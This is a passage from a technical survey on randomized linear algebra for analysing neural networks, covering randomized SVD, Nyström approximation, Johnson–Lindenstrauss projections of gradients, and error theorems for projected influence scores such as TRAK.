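In the worked example, averaging the estimates from the probes $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ gave the exact answer. The probes are perpendicular and span the whole space, so one overestimates by as much as the other underestimates. *BOLT* (Yeon, Ghosal and Anitescu, 2025) uses this effect by drawing a block of $b$ random vectors, making them perpendicular to one another, and running a block version of Lanczos on the whole block. Yeon and colleagues state that the error falls in proportion to $1/b$ on nearly flat spectra, which matches the rate of Hutch++ without using a low-rank approximation.

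Their own variance formula suggests a much smaller benefit for large matrices. It equals the variance of $b$ independent spherical probes multiplied by

$$\frac{n-b}{n-1} .$$

For a $200 \times 200$ matrix, the size used to test convergence, a block of 100 vectors halves the variance. For a matrix with 8 billion rows, a block of 1,000 reduces it by about one part in 8 million. The typical error therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{b}$ until the block covers a substantial share of the space. The $1/b$ result is a guaranteed upper bound on the error, and it exceeds the typical error from the variance formula at every block size.

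BOLT was more accurate than Hutch++ on a flat spectrum with eigenvalues derived from random numbers between 1 and 2. This fits the table above, since Hutch++ uses two thirds of its products to capture eigenvalues that are not much larger than the rest. But the test matrix was diagonal, and a single $\pm 1$ probe gives the trace of a diagonal matrix exactly. Blocks do have a practical advantage, because modern hardware multiplies a matrix by several vectors at once more efficiently than one at a time. The survey suggests blocks of five to ten probes for that reason.

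A second version of BOLT handles matrices too large for even one full product. It samples small square blocks along the diagonal and applies the function $f$ to each block separately, which introduces a structural error whenever the entries outside the blocks affect the result. For the $2 \times 2$ matrix above, the trace of the logarithm is $\log 5$, but blocks of size one give $\log 2 + \log 3 = \log 6$ on average, regardless of the number of samples.

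## Theorems on randomized SVD and random projection

Hutch++ finds the dominant directions of a matrix only to reduce the noise in a trace estimate. For many interpretability questions, those directions are themselves the answer. The singular value decomposition (SVD) defines them for any $m \times n$ matrix, square or not:

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

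The vectors $v_i$ are orthonormal, as are the $u_i$, and $A$ maps $v_i$ to $\sigma_i u_i$. If $A$ is a Jacobian, $v_1$ is the input change with the largest effect and $u_1$ is the direction of that effect. As Dereziński and Mahoney explain, no matrix of rank $k$ approximates $A$ better than the first $k$ terms of this sum. The Frobenius norm of the error is $\bigl(\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2\bigr)^{1/2}$, which depends only on the tail of the spectrum.

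### The algorithm and its error bound

Randomized SVD finds a nearly optimal approximation from matrix-vector products alone. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, brought together earlier versions of the method and proved precise error bounds. For a target rank $k$ and $p$ extra vectors, it works as follows:

1. Draw an $n \times (k+p)$ test matrix $\Omega$ with independent Gaussian entries.
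2. Compute $Y = A\Omega$.
3. Compute a matrix $Q$ whose columns are an orthonormal basis for the columns of $Y$.
4. Compute $B = Q^\top A$, which has only $k+p$ rows.
5. Compute the exact SVD of this small matrix, $B = \tilde U \Sigma V^\top$, and set $U = Q\tilde U$.

The result is $A \approx QB = U\Sigma V^\top$. For a network's Jacobian, step 2 takes $k+p$ Jacobian-vector products and step 4 takes $k+p$ vector-Jacobian products. The products within each step are independent, so they can run in parallel, whereas Lanczos must compute each product before starting the next.

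The $2 \times 2$ matrix from the previous section, with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, illustrates the steps. The test vector $(1, 1)$ gives $Y = (3, 4)$, and scaling $Y$ to unit length gives $Q = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $B = (2, 3)$, and its length, 3.606, estimates the largest singular value, which is 3.618.

The test matrix has to be random because, as Epperly and colleagues point out, for any fixed choice of probe vectors there are matrices whose important directions barely overlap with them. Drawing more than $k$ vectors, known as oversampling, guards against an unlucky draw. If $A$ had rank exactly $k$, $k$ random vectors would suffice, but the tail pushes each column of $Y$ slightly out of the space spanned by $u_1, \dots, u_k$, so $k$ columns may fail to capture that space. Halko and colleagues found that 5 or 10 extra vectors often give excellent results.

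Their bound on the expected error, for $k$ and $p$ of at least 2, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A - QQ^\top A \rVert_F \;\le\; \Bigl(1 + \frac{k}{p-1}\Bigr)^{1/2} \Bigl(\sum_{i>k} \sigma_i^2\Bigr)^{1/2} .$$

With $k = 10$ and $p = 11$, the first factor is $\sqrt{1 + 10/10} = \sqrt 2$, so the expected error is at most 1.41 times the optimum. The factor is 1.87 with $p = 5$ and 1.05 with $p = 101$. The optimum is the error of the best rank-$k$ approximation, whereas the randomized approximation has rank $k+p$.

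The first factor reflects sampling error. The second is structural error, which even an exact SVD cut off at rank $k$ would have.

### Slowly decaying spectra

The factor of $\sqrt 2$ for $k = 10$ and $p = 11$ is harmless only if the tail is small. Approximating $A$ by the zero matrix gives an error of $\lVert A \rVert_F$, so once the tail holds more than half of the squared Frobenius norm, the bound no longer guarantees a smaller error than that.

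Tropp and Webber (2023) show in *Randomized algorithms for low-rank matrix approximation* that adding a little noise to every entry of a matrix can make randomized SVD much less accurate. They applied it with 100 random vectors to a $10{,}000 \times 10{,}000$ diagonal matrix with exponentially decaying entries (1, 0.905, 0.819, ...), and it reproduced the leading entries to three decimal places. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to every entry. The top left entry rose only to 1.001, but the approximation gave 0.270 for it with 100 random vectors and 0.779 with 1,000.

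Each entry of the noise is tiny, but the squares of all 100 million entries add up to about 400, compared with 5.5 for the original matrix. The noise therefore accounts for almost 99% of the noisy matrix's squared Frobenius norm. Multiplying the noisy matrix by a random vector gives a component of about 1 along the leading direction and noise of length about 20, so the basis $Q$ mostly captures noise.

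Power iterations are the usual remedy. They replace $Y = A\Omega$ with

$$Y = (AA^\top)^q A\,\Omega ,$$

which has the effect of raising every singular value to the power $2q+1$ while leaving the singular vectors unchanged. In the example, the noise has singular values of up to 0.4. One power iteration leaves the leading component at about 1 and shrinks the noise from a length of 20 to about 1.8, and a second shrinks it to about 0.2. Tropp and Webber obtained 0.997 for the top left entry after five multiplications by blocks of 100 vectors, where plain randomized SVD uses two. Block Krylov iteration, which builds its basis from all the intermediate products instead of only the last, gave 0.999 after the same number of multiplications. It needs more storage, which is a drawback when each vector has billions of entries.

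Halko and colleagues proved a bound that shows the same effect. It concerns the spectral norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$, the largest singular value of the error, and uses $2k$ random vectors:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A - U\Sigma V^\top \rVert \;\le\; \Bigl[1 + 4\sqrt{\tfrac{2\min\{m,n\}}{k-1}}\,\Bigr]^{1/(2q+1)} \sigma_{k+1} .$$

For a $10{,}000 \times 10{,}000$ matrix and $k = 10$, the factor in front of $\sigma_{k+1}$ is about 190 without power iterations, 5.7 with one and 2.9 with two. Each iteration adds two more rounds of products. In low-precision arithmetic, the columns of $Y$ must also be orthonormalized between multiplications, or the weaker directions are lost to rounding error.

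Better directions do not make the tail any smaller. Even the best rank-100 approximation of the noisy matrix omits about 95% of its squared Frobenius norm. In that example the omission is welcome, since the tail is noise. In a curvature matrix the tail may consist of many directions that each matter a little, and then no low-rank approximation is adequate. Users can check which case they are in, at least roughly, because

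$$\lVert A - QQ^\top A \rVert_F^2 = \lVert A \rVert_F^2 - \lVert B \rVert_F^2 .$$

The algorithm already computes $B$, and a few random probes give an estimate of $\lVert A \rVert_F^2$.

### Nyström approximation

The Gauss-Newton matrix and the eNTK are positive semidefinite, meaning that they have no negative eigenvalues. Randomized SVD makes no use of this property. The Nyström approximation does, and it needs only one round of products, $Y = A\Omega$:

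$$\hat A = Y\,(\Omega^\top Y)^{\dagger}\, Y^\top ,$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when that exists. Udell (2026), in *Hunting the Hessian*, lists its main properties. With $s$ random vectors it takes $s$ products and stores $s$ vectors, $\hat A$ is itself positive semidefinite, and $v^\top \hat A v$ is never larger than $v^\top A v$. It can therefore underestimate the curvature along a direction but never overestimate it.

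For the $2 \times 2$ matrix and the test vector $(1, 1)$, $Y$ is again $(3, 4)$ and $\Omega^\top Y = 7$, so

$$\hat A = \frac17 \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The Nyström approximation has a Frobenius error of 1.43 after one product. Randomized SVD has an error of 1.41 after two products, and the best possible rank-one error is 1.38. A second product, with $Q = (0.6, 0.8)$ as the test vector, reduces the Nyström error to 1.39. Tropp and Webber prove in general that, given the same basis $Q$ and the same product $AQ$, the Nyström error is never larger than the error of $QQ^\top A$.

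Adding damping to $\hat A$ makes it easy to invert, but the tail then matters in a new way. Tropp and Webber bound the error in the inverse by

$$\lVert (A + \lambda I)^{-1} - (\hat A + \lambda I)^{-1} \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert A - \hat A \rVert}{\lambda^2} .$$

Since the inverse can be as large as $1/\lambda$, the bound is useful only if the discarded curvature is small compared with the damping. Suppose a discarded direction has curvature $4\lambda$. The correct inverse gives it a weight of $1/(5\lambda)$, but the approximation treats its curvature as zero and gives it a weight of $1/\lambda$, which is five times the correct weight.

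Udell mainly uses $\hat A$ as a preconditioner, a rough inverse that speeds up an iterative solver for the exact system. This avoids the problem above, because a poor approximation adds iterations but does not change the solution the solver converges to.

### A check against an exact SVD

Cao and Zhang (2026), in *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks*, compared randomized and exact SVD on the Jacobian of a trained network's outputs with respect to its parameters. Their method improves a trained network's predictions by solving a least-squares problem within the Jacobian's leading right singular directions. The test network had four hidden layers of 32 neurons and was trained to reproduce a smooth function of two variables. With 2,000 training points and about 3,300 parameters, its Jacobian was small enough to store and factorize exactly.

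They built the correction three ways, using an exact SVD, 20 rounds of subspace iteration, and randomized SVD with 50 extra vectors. The three curves of test error against rank nearly overlapped. At rank 400, the exact SVD took 16.37 seconds, subspace iteration 1.22 seconds, and randomized SVD 0.18 seconds. The output patterns produced by individual singular directions also agreed closely, apart from small differences in some of the weaker ones.

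The theory predicts such differences. According to a bound that Tropp and Webber quote, an approximate singular vector is reliable if the error $\lVert A - \hat A \rVert$ is much smaller than the gap between its singular value and the nearest other one. When two singular values are nearly equal, an algorithm can accurately find the plane spanned by their vectors and still return the wrong pair of vectors within it. This error does not affect Cao and Zhang's correction, which depends only on the whole subspace. It would matter more to a researcher who wants to interpret the 300th singular vector by itself.

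The test was also favourable to sketching. Cao and Zhang report that the conditioning of their least-squares problems worsens rapidly as the rank grows, which indicates that the singular values fall quickly. The largest sketch, with 450 vectors, covered more than a fifth of the 2,000 output directions. For a language model with billions of parameters, a few hundred vectors would cover a far smaller share, and the result would depend much more on the spectrum.

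### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Randomized SVD adapts its basis to the matrix, whereas random projection multiplies every gradient $g$ by the same random matrix $P$, with $d$ rows and $D$ columns, to get a short vector $Pg$. Because $P$ is chosen independently of the gradients, random projection can compress them one at a time, including ones computed months later.

Suppose that the entries of $P$ are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, and let $p_i$ be its rows multiplied by $\sqrt d$. Then

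$$\langle Px, Py \rangle = \frac1d \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i^\top (x y^\top)\, p_i ,$$

which is the Girard–Hutchinson estimate of the trace of $xy^\top$ from $d$ probes. That trace is $\langle x, y \rangle$, so random projection preserves inner products on average. If $x$ and $y$ are nearly perpendicular, the typical error is $\lVert x \rVert \lVert y \rVert / \sqrt d$.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to many vectors at once. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, states it as follows. For any $N$ vectors and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is a map into a space whose dimension $d$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2} \log N$ such that every pair satisfies

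$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\lVert x - y \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Px - Py \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,\lVert x - y \rVert^2 .$$

The original dimension $D$ does not appear. For Gaussian projections, a standard tail bound shows that a random draw succeeds with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{2 \ln (N^2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3} .$$

For a million gradients, a 10% error and a 99% chance of success, $d$ is about 14,000, whether the model has a million parameters or a trillion. A billion gradients would need about 20,000. Halving the error increases $d$ much more, to about 53,000 for a million gradients. Freksen also reports a 2017 result by Larsen and Nelson that rules out a substantially smaller dimension for worst-case sets of vectors, even with nonlinear maps.

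Inner products come with a weaker guarantee than distances:

$$\bigl|\langle Px, Py\rangle - \langle x, y\rangle\bigr| \;\le\; \varepsilon\, \lVert x \rVert \lVert y \rVert .$$

The lemma bounds the error in a projected inner product relative to the lengths of the vectors, not to the inner product itself. If two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.01, a projection with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ may get even the sign wrong. Projection therefore preserves large similarities with far less relative error than small ones. The lemma also does not cover inner products weighted by an inverse curvature matrix, as in influence scores, which need separate theorems.

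The dimension $d$ must grow roughly in proportion to $t$ to preserve every vector in a $t$-dimensional subspace, rather than just a finite set. According to Dereziński and Mahoney, if the columns of a matrix $M$ span such a subspace, projecting them with $d$ this large preserves every eigenvalue of $M^\top M$ to within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$.

### Projecting a gradient with a billion entries

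A dense Gaussian projection is easy to analyse but requires a lot of computation and storage. The table compares it with three less demanding families for $D = 10^9$ and $d = 10^4$, assuming that all the parameters belong to one square weight matrix with about 31,600 rows. Operation counts include both multiplications and additions, and storage is calculated at two bytes per number.

| Projection | Storage | Operations per gradient | Guarantee |
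|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Gaussian | 20 TB | $10^{13}$ | Johnson–Lindenstrauss at the optimal dimension |
| Sparse, 140 nonzeros per column | 280 GB | $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ | Same, up to constants |
| Subsampled Hadamard | 125 MB | $3 \times 10^{10}$ | Same form, with a somewhat larger dimension |
| Kronecker, two $100 \times 31{,}600$ factors | 13 MB | $10^{11}$, or $6 \times 10^6$ per token | Much weaker for some gradients |

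Software can regenerate the random numbers from a seed instead of storing them, which saves memory but not time. Computing the gradient for a passage of 1,000 tokens takes about $3 \times 10^{12}$ operations, so a dense projection takes more operations than computing the gradient it compresses. The other three projections take far fewer.

A sparse projection adds each gradient entry, with a random sign, to a few random positions in the sketch. Freksen gives a running time proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1} \log N$ per nonzero entry, which is about 140 in this example if the constant is 1. Using too few positions is risky when a gradient has a handful of very large entries, because two of them may land in the same position.

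The Hadamard method spreads out large entries before sampling. It flips the sign of each entry of the gradient at random, multiplies the result by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same absolute value, and keeps a random sample of the output. For example, if the gradient is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, sampling two entries directly and rescaling gives a squared length of either 0 or 2. After the transform, every entry is $\pm\tfrac12$, so any two entries give a squared length of exactly 1 with the same rescaling. A fast algorithm does the multiplication in about $D \log_2 D$ operations, but it needs the whole gradient in memory and moves data in patterns that do not suit every chip. Schioppa's 2024 gradient sketches address this difficulty.

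Kronecker projections use the structure of the gradient itself. As in K-FAC, a layer's gradient for one token is the Kronecker product $a \otimes \delta$ of its activation and output gradient, and

$$(P_A \otimes P_S)(a \otimes \delta) = (P_A a) \otimes (P_S \delta) .$$

Projecting the two short vectors is enough, so the full gradient never has to exist. The price is accuracy. With Gaussian factors of $d_A$ and $d_S$ rows, the relative variance of the squared length of such a gradient is

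$$\Bigl(1 + \frac{2}{d_A}\Bigr)\Bigl(1 + \frac{2}{d_S}\Bigr) - 1 .$$

For $d_A = d_S = 100$, the typical error of the Kronecker projection is 20%. A dense projection to the same 10,000 entries has an error of 1.4%, and a dense projection to 50 entries would have an error of 20%. Single-token gradients are the worst case, and the gap between the two methods shrinks when a gradient sums contributions from many dissimilar tokens.

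A Khatri–Rao projection draws a new pair of random vectors for every entry of the sketch, which reduces the error to 2.8%. It needs about 1.3 GB of random numbers and 100 times as many operations per token. With Gaussian vectors, its variance grows exponentially with the number of factors in the product, but a linear layer needs only two.

All these families can also replace the Gaussian test matrix in randomized SVD. *Faster Linear Algebra Algorithms with Structured Random Matrices* (Camaño, Epperly and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weaker condition than the usual one is enough. The test matrix must preserve squared lengths on average and, with high probability, must not shrink any vector in a given low-dimensional subspace by more than a constant factor. It may stretch some vectors a great deal, because stretching distorts information without destroying it, as shrinking to zero would.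 Under this condition, the errors of randomized SVD and Nyström approximation are within a constant factor of the optimum. The title of *Oblivious Subspace Injection Is Not Enough for Relative Error* (2026) indicates that the condition does not guarantee an error within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the optimum.

Camaño and colleagues tried sparse, trigonometric and Khatri–Rao test matrices $\Omega$ on 2,314 matrices $A$ from a standard collection, at rank 200. The error was usually almost the same as with a Gaussian test matrix and never more than four times as large, and sparse test matrices could cut the time for computing $A\Omega$ by a factor of 100. This speedup requires access to the entries of $A$. If $A$ is a Hessian or Jacobian available only through automatic differentiation, each column of $\Omega$ requires one full matrix-vector product, however simple the structure of $\Omega$.

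## Theorems on influence scores computed from projected gradients

Let $g$ be the gradient of a training example and $q$ the gradient of the query. Methods that work with projected gradients replace the influence score $\mathcal I_\lambda = q^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$ with

$$\tilde{\mathcal I}_\lambda = (Pq)^\top \bigl(PGP^\top + \lambda I\bigr)^{-1} (Pg) .$$

The matrix in the middle now has only $d$ rows. For $d = 10{,}000$ it takes up 200 MB at half precision and is easy to invert.

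Developers of such methods usually justify them with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that the lemma does not bound the error from projecting a matrix and then inverting it.

A short calculation shows how large that error can be. Let $G$ be the empirical Fisher matrix, the average of $g_i g_i^\top$ over $N$ training examples, and leave out the damping. Call an example's score on itself its self-influence. After projection, the self-influences add up to

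$$\sum_{i=1}^N (Pg_i)^\top (PGP^\top)^{-1} Pg_i = \operatorname{tr}\bigl[(PGP^\top)^{-1}\, N\, PGP^\top\bigr] = Nd ,$$

so their average is $d$. Without projection, the same calculation gives an average of $r$, the rank of $G$. A million linearly independent gradients have $r = 1{,}000{,}000$. The lemma allows a projection to about 14,000 entries at 10% accuracy, which barely changes the length of any gradient but reduces the average self-influence by a factor of about 70.

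### The rank barrier

Hu and colleagues prove that, without damping, a projection preserves all scores between gradients in the span of $G$ if and only if it sends no nonzero vector in that span to zero. This requires $d \ge r$, and a Gaussian projection with at least $r$ rows meets the condition with probability 1.

Above the barrier, the scores are exact even though the projection distorts lengths. Suppose that $G$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue and that $P$ triples the length of its eigenvector. Each of the two projected gradients then contributes a factor of 3 to the score, but the projected curvature grows by a factor of 9, so inverting it cancels both factors. Below the barrier, some direction $u$ in the span satisfies $Pu = 0$. Its projected self-influence is zero although its true self-influence is positive, so no guarantee on the relative error can hold for every gradient.

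In a network with far more parameters than training examples, the gradients of different examples are usually linearly independent, so $r$ is about $N$. An undamped method would then need as many entries per compressed gradient as there are training examples.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses TRAK, an attribution method that projects gradients, in its undamped form and for models with fewer parameters than training examples. When the query is itself a training example, projecting gradients from $D$ to $d$ entries shrinks that example's score by a factor of about $d/D$. Scores on unrelated queries shrink less, by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/D}$, so a severe projection can erase the difference between the two kinds of score.

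In a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters, the 5th percentile of scores on identical queries was 1.49 times the 95th percentile of scores on unrelated ones before projection. This ratio fell to 1.11 when the projected gradients had 100 entries and to 0.42 when they had 20. With 20 entries, many unrelated examples scored higher than some identical ones.

### Damping and the effective dimension

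Damping changes the requirement. Let $d_{\mathrm{eff}}(\lambda) = \sum_i \mu_i/(\mu_i + \lambda)$ be the effective dimension of $G$, where $\mu_i$ are its eigenvalues. Hu and colleagues prove that if

$$d \;\ge\; C\, \frac{d_{\mathrm{eff}}(\lambda) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant $C$, then with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ every pair of gradients in the span of $G$ satisfies

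$$\bigl|\tilde{\mathcal I}_\lambda - \mathcal I_\lambda\bigr| \;\le\; \varepsilon\, \sqrt{q^\top G^\dagger q}\; \sqrt{g^\top G^\dagger g} .$$

The square roots contain the undamped self-influences of the two gradients.

Take a curvature matrix with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and damping of 1. Its rank is 4, and its effective dimension is

$$\frac{100}{101} + \frac{10}{11} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.1}{1.1} \approx 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 2.49 .$$

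The saving is small here, but it grows with the number of weak directions. Adding 10,000 directions with curvature 0.00001 would raise the rank from 4 to 10,004 but increase the effective dimension by only 0.1.

The proof starts by writing each gradient in the span as $g = G^{1/2} y$, so that the squared length of $y$ is the undamped self-influence of $g$. In these coordinates, the projected score differs from the true one only in that $\tilde G = G^{1/2} P^\top P\, G^{1/2}$ takes the place of $G$. It is then enough to show that

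$$\bigl(1 - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\bigr)(G + \lambda I) \;\preceq\; \tilde G + \lambda I \;\preceq\; \bigl(1 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\bigr)(G + \lambda I) ,$$

where $X \preceq Y$ means that $Y - X$ has no negative eigenvalues. Because $\lambda I$ appears on both sides, the projection can be careless with weak directions. If it doubles the curvature of 0.1 in the example, the damped curvature rises from 1.1 to 1.2, a change of 9%. If it doubles the curvature of 100, the damped curvature almost doubles as well. A proof that required accuracy in every direction would need $d$ to grow with the rank.

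For Gaussian projections, this dependence on $d_{\mathrm{eff}}(\lambda)/\varepsilon^2$ is the best possible in the worst case. Hu and colleagues prove this with a matrix that has $k$ eigenvalues equal to $\lambda$ and the rest close to zero, so its effective dimension is about $k/2$. With probability at least 3/80, the projection distorts the squared length of some vector in the span of the corresponding $k$ eigenvectors by a fraction of at least $\tfrac12\sqrt{k/d}$, and the influence scores then have an error of the same order.

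### How much the error bound allows

The bound limits the absolute error, so how useful it is depends on the size of the score. For a gradient along an eigenvector with curvature $\mu$, the bound allows an error in self-influence of up to $\varepsilon(1 + \lambda/\mu)$ times the damped score. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and damping $\lambda = 1$, that is about 10% of the score for curvature 100, 20% for curvature 1 and 110% for curvature 0.1, where the error may exceed the score. A score close to zero may also change sign, as with plain inner products.

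More damping reduces the effective dimension and makes the guarantee easier to satisfy, but it also changes the quantity being estimated. As $\lambda$ grows, the score approaches $q^\top g/\lambda$, which does not depend on curvature. The score also shrinks, while the error allowance stays the same. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$ in the example, no score exceeds 0.091 times the product of the two square roots, so a method that returned zero for every pair would satisfy the bound with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

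Most users look at the ranking of the scores, and a small error in each score does not guarantee that the ranking is correct. Mukherjee, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Approximation for Interpretable Representer Landmarks*, address this problem for a related method, which ranks training examples by their eNTK entries multiplied by fitted coefficients. They put an interval around each score and certify a top-$K$ list only if every interval inside the list lies above every interval outside it. In a small synthetic example, the gap between the top five and the rest was 28 times smaller than the uncertainty from refitting the coefficients alone, so the list would have failed their test however large the projection was.

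### Projection as extra damping

Part of the error is systematic. LeJeune, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotics of the Sketched Pseudoinverse*, prove that, for large matrices and projections with independent random entries, the projected inverse behaves like the full inverse with a different damping $\mu$:

$$P^\top (PGP^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} P \;\simeq\; (G + \mu I)^{-1}, \qquad \lambda = \mu \Bigl(1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{eff}}(\mu)}{d}\Bigr) .$$

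If $\lambda \ge 0$, then $\mu \ge \lambda$. The result holds in the limit where $d$ and $D$ grow in proportion, so it is only approximate at a fixed size.

The table applies this formula to a matrix in which each of the four eigenvalues above occurs 1,000 times. The matrix has rank 4,000 and an effective dimension of about 2,490 at damping 1.

| Entries per projected gradient | Equivalent damping for $\lambda = 0$ | Equivalent damping for $\lambda = 1$ |
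|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | 37 |
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 25,000 | 0 | 1.1 |

A projection smaller than the rank therefore adds damping even if the user sets none. Averaging the scores over many projections of the same size removes random scatter but not this shrinkage. The user can compensate by choosing a smaller $\lambda$. With 5,000 entries, for example, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 gives an equivalent damping of 1. A nonnegative $\lambda$ can make this correction whenever $d$ is at least the effective dimension at the intended damping.

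This effect probably explains why TRAK's linear datamodeling score (LDS) sometimes fell when its developers used larger projections, although these preserve more information. The LDS, a common measure of attribution methods, is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) attribute the drop to poorly tuned damping. With 8,192 entries, TRAK did badly at low damping, but once they tuned the damping, larger projections gave a higher LDS. They reason that a larger projected matrix is closer to being singular. LeJeune and colleagues' formula is consistent with this explanation, since a small projection adds damping that a large one does not.

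### Kronecker-structured projections

A projection with the same structure as K-FAC's curvature $A \otimes S$ has the form $P_A \otimes P_S$. The proof above does not cover this projection because its rows are not independent. Hu and colleagues split the projection's error into a part from $P_A$, a part from $P_S$ and a product of the two, and bound each separately.

Without damping, the rank barrier applies to each factor, so $P_A$ needs at least as many rows as the rank of $A$, and $P_S$ at least as many as the rank of $S$. With damping, the number of rows in $P_A$ must be proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the effective dimension of $A$, computed with damping $\lambda/\lVert S \rVert$. The same condition applies to $P_S$, with $A$ and $S$ swapped. The theorem assumes that $\lambda$ is at most $\lVert A \rVert \lVert S \rVert$, the largest eigenvalue of $A \otimes S$.

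If $A$ has eigenvalues 10 and 1 and $S$ has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, their Kronecker product has the same four eigenvalues as before. Both factors then have damping 0.1, and their effective dimensions are 1.90 for $A$ and 1.49 for $S$. The product of these two dimensions is 2.83, only slightly larger than 2.49.

The accuracy requirement matters much more. Both factors of a Kronecker projection must be accurate to within $\varepsilon$, so the total number of entries grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an unstructured projection. Ignoring constants, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 requires about 250 entries with an unstructured projection and 28,000 with a Kronecker projection. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to the Kronecker structure rather than a loose proof, but they give no matching lower bound. The variance formula for single-token gradients in the previous section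 has the same dependence on accuracy.

The guarantee compares the projected score with the K-FAC score, so it does not bound K-FAC's structural error. It also does not extend to EK-FAC, whose corrected eigenvalues no longer form a Kronecker product.

### Queries outside the training span

So far, both gradients have been in the span of $G$. For the empirical Fisher matrix, every training gradient is in the span, but the gradient of a new query usually has a component $q_\perp$ orthogonal to it. That component doesn't affect the true score, because $(G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$ stays in the span and is therefore perpendicular to $q_\perp$. A projection mixes the span with its orthogonal complement, and Hu and colleagues call the resulting error leakage.

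Projection can produce a nonzero score when the true score is zero, even with only two parameters. Let $G$ have curvature 1 along the first axis and 0 along the second, with $\lambda = 1$, $g = (1, 0)$ and $q = (0, 1)$. The true score is zero, but projecting with the single row $(1, 1)$ gives $1/(1+1) = 0.5$, and projecting with the row $(1, -1)$ gives $-0.5$.

For $k$ queries, Hu and colleagues prove that with high probability the leakage is at most

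$$\varepsilon\, \lVert g \rVert\, \lVert q_\perp \rVert \left( \frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{2 \lVert G \rVert}{\lambda^2} \right) \qquad\text{if}\qquad d \;\ge\; C\, \frac{r + \log(k/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

The number of queries matters little because it enters only through a logarithm. But the theorem depends on the rank $r$ instead of the effective dimension, so for new queries it no longer guarantees the reduction in dimension that damping made possible. The factor in brackets can also be large. With a largest eigenvalue of 100 and damping of 1, it is 201, while the true score between two unit-length gradients in the four-eigenvalue example is at most 0.91. The bound is useful there only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0045.

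### Measured errors

Leakage was much less of a problem in practice. Hu and colleagues tested sparse projections on logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron for handwritten digits, and on a nine-layer residual network for two classes of photographs. Each model had 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples, so the rank of the empirical Fisher matrix was at most 5,000. Its eigenvalues fell quickly, so the effective dimension was much smaller than the rank at moderate damping. They divided each error by the two square roots in the theorem and recorded the 95th percentile. This percentile began to fall once $d$ was about as large as the effective dimension, even though the test gradients could have components outside the span of the training gradients.

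Projection was most accurate with strong damping, but LDS, which measures how well the scores predict retraining, usually peaked at an intermediate value. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing the damping that maximizes LDS on a small validation set, using a large projection, and then setting $d$ to a multiple of the effective dimension at that damping. Multiples between 10 and 100 were sufficient in their experiments. A multiple of 100 keeps $d$ below the rank barrier only if the effective dimension is less than 1% of the rank, which here means less than 50.

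The second step requires an estimate of the effective dimension, which stochastic Lanczos quadrature can provide. Mukherjee and colleagues report estimates within 0.72% of the exact value for their kernels. The first step is harder with a large language model because computing LDS requires retraining the model many times.

The theorems concern how closely projected scores match the unprojected score, which only estimates what retraining would do. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that low-curvature directions, which damping makes safe to ignore, may matter for predicting the actual effect of leaving out an example. If so, a projection could accurately preserve a damped score that has already lost useful information.

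### Directions fitted to the training gradients

The lower bound for Gaussian projections does not apply to methods that look at the gradients before choosing which directions to keep. Heo and colleagues derive the best choice when each training gradient must be stored as $k$ numbers, each a linear function of the gradient, before anyone knows the queries. They first half-whiten the gradients:

$$\tilde g = (G + \lambda I)^{-1/2} g , \qquad \tilde q = (G + \lambda I)^{-1/2} q , \qquad \mathcal I_\lambda = \tilde q^\top \tilde g .$$

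Dividing each gradient component by the square root of its damped curvature turns the influence score into an ordinary inner product. The criterion is the squared error for the worst query with $\lVert \tilde q \rVert \le 1$, averaged over the training examples.

If the stored numbers retain only part of $\tilde g$, the error is the inner product of $\tilde q$ with the omitted part. The worst query points along the omitted part, so the worst error equals that part's length. The best representation therefore minimizes the average squared length of the omitted part. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the average of $\tilde g \tilde g^\top$. The average squared length that remains is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

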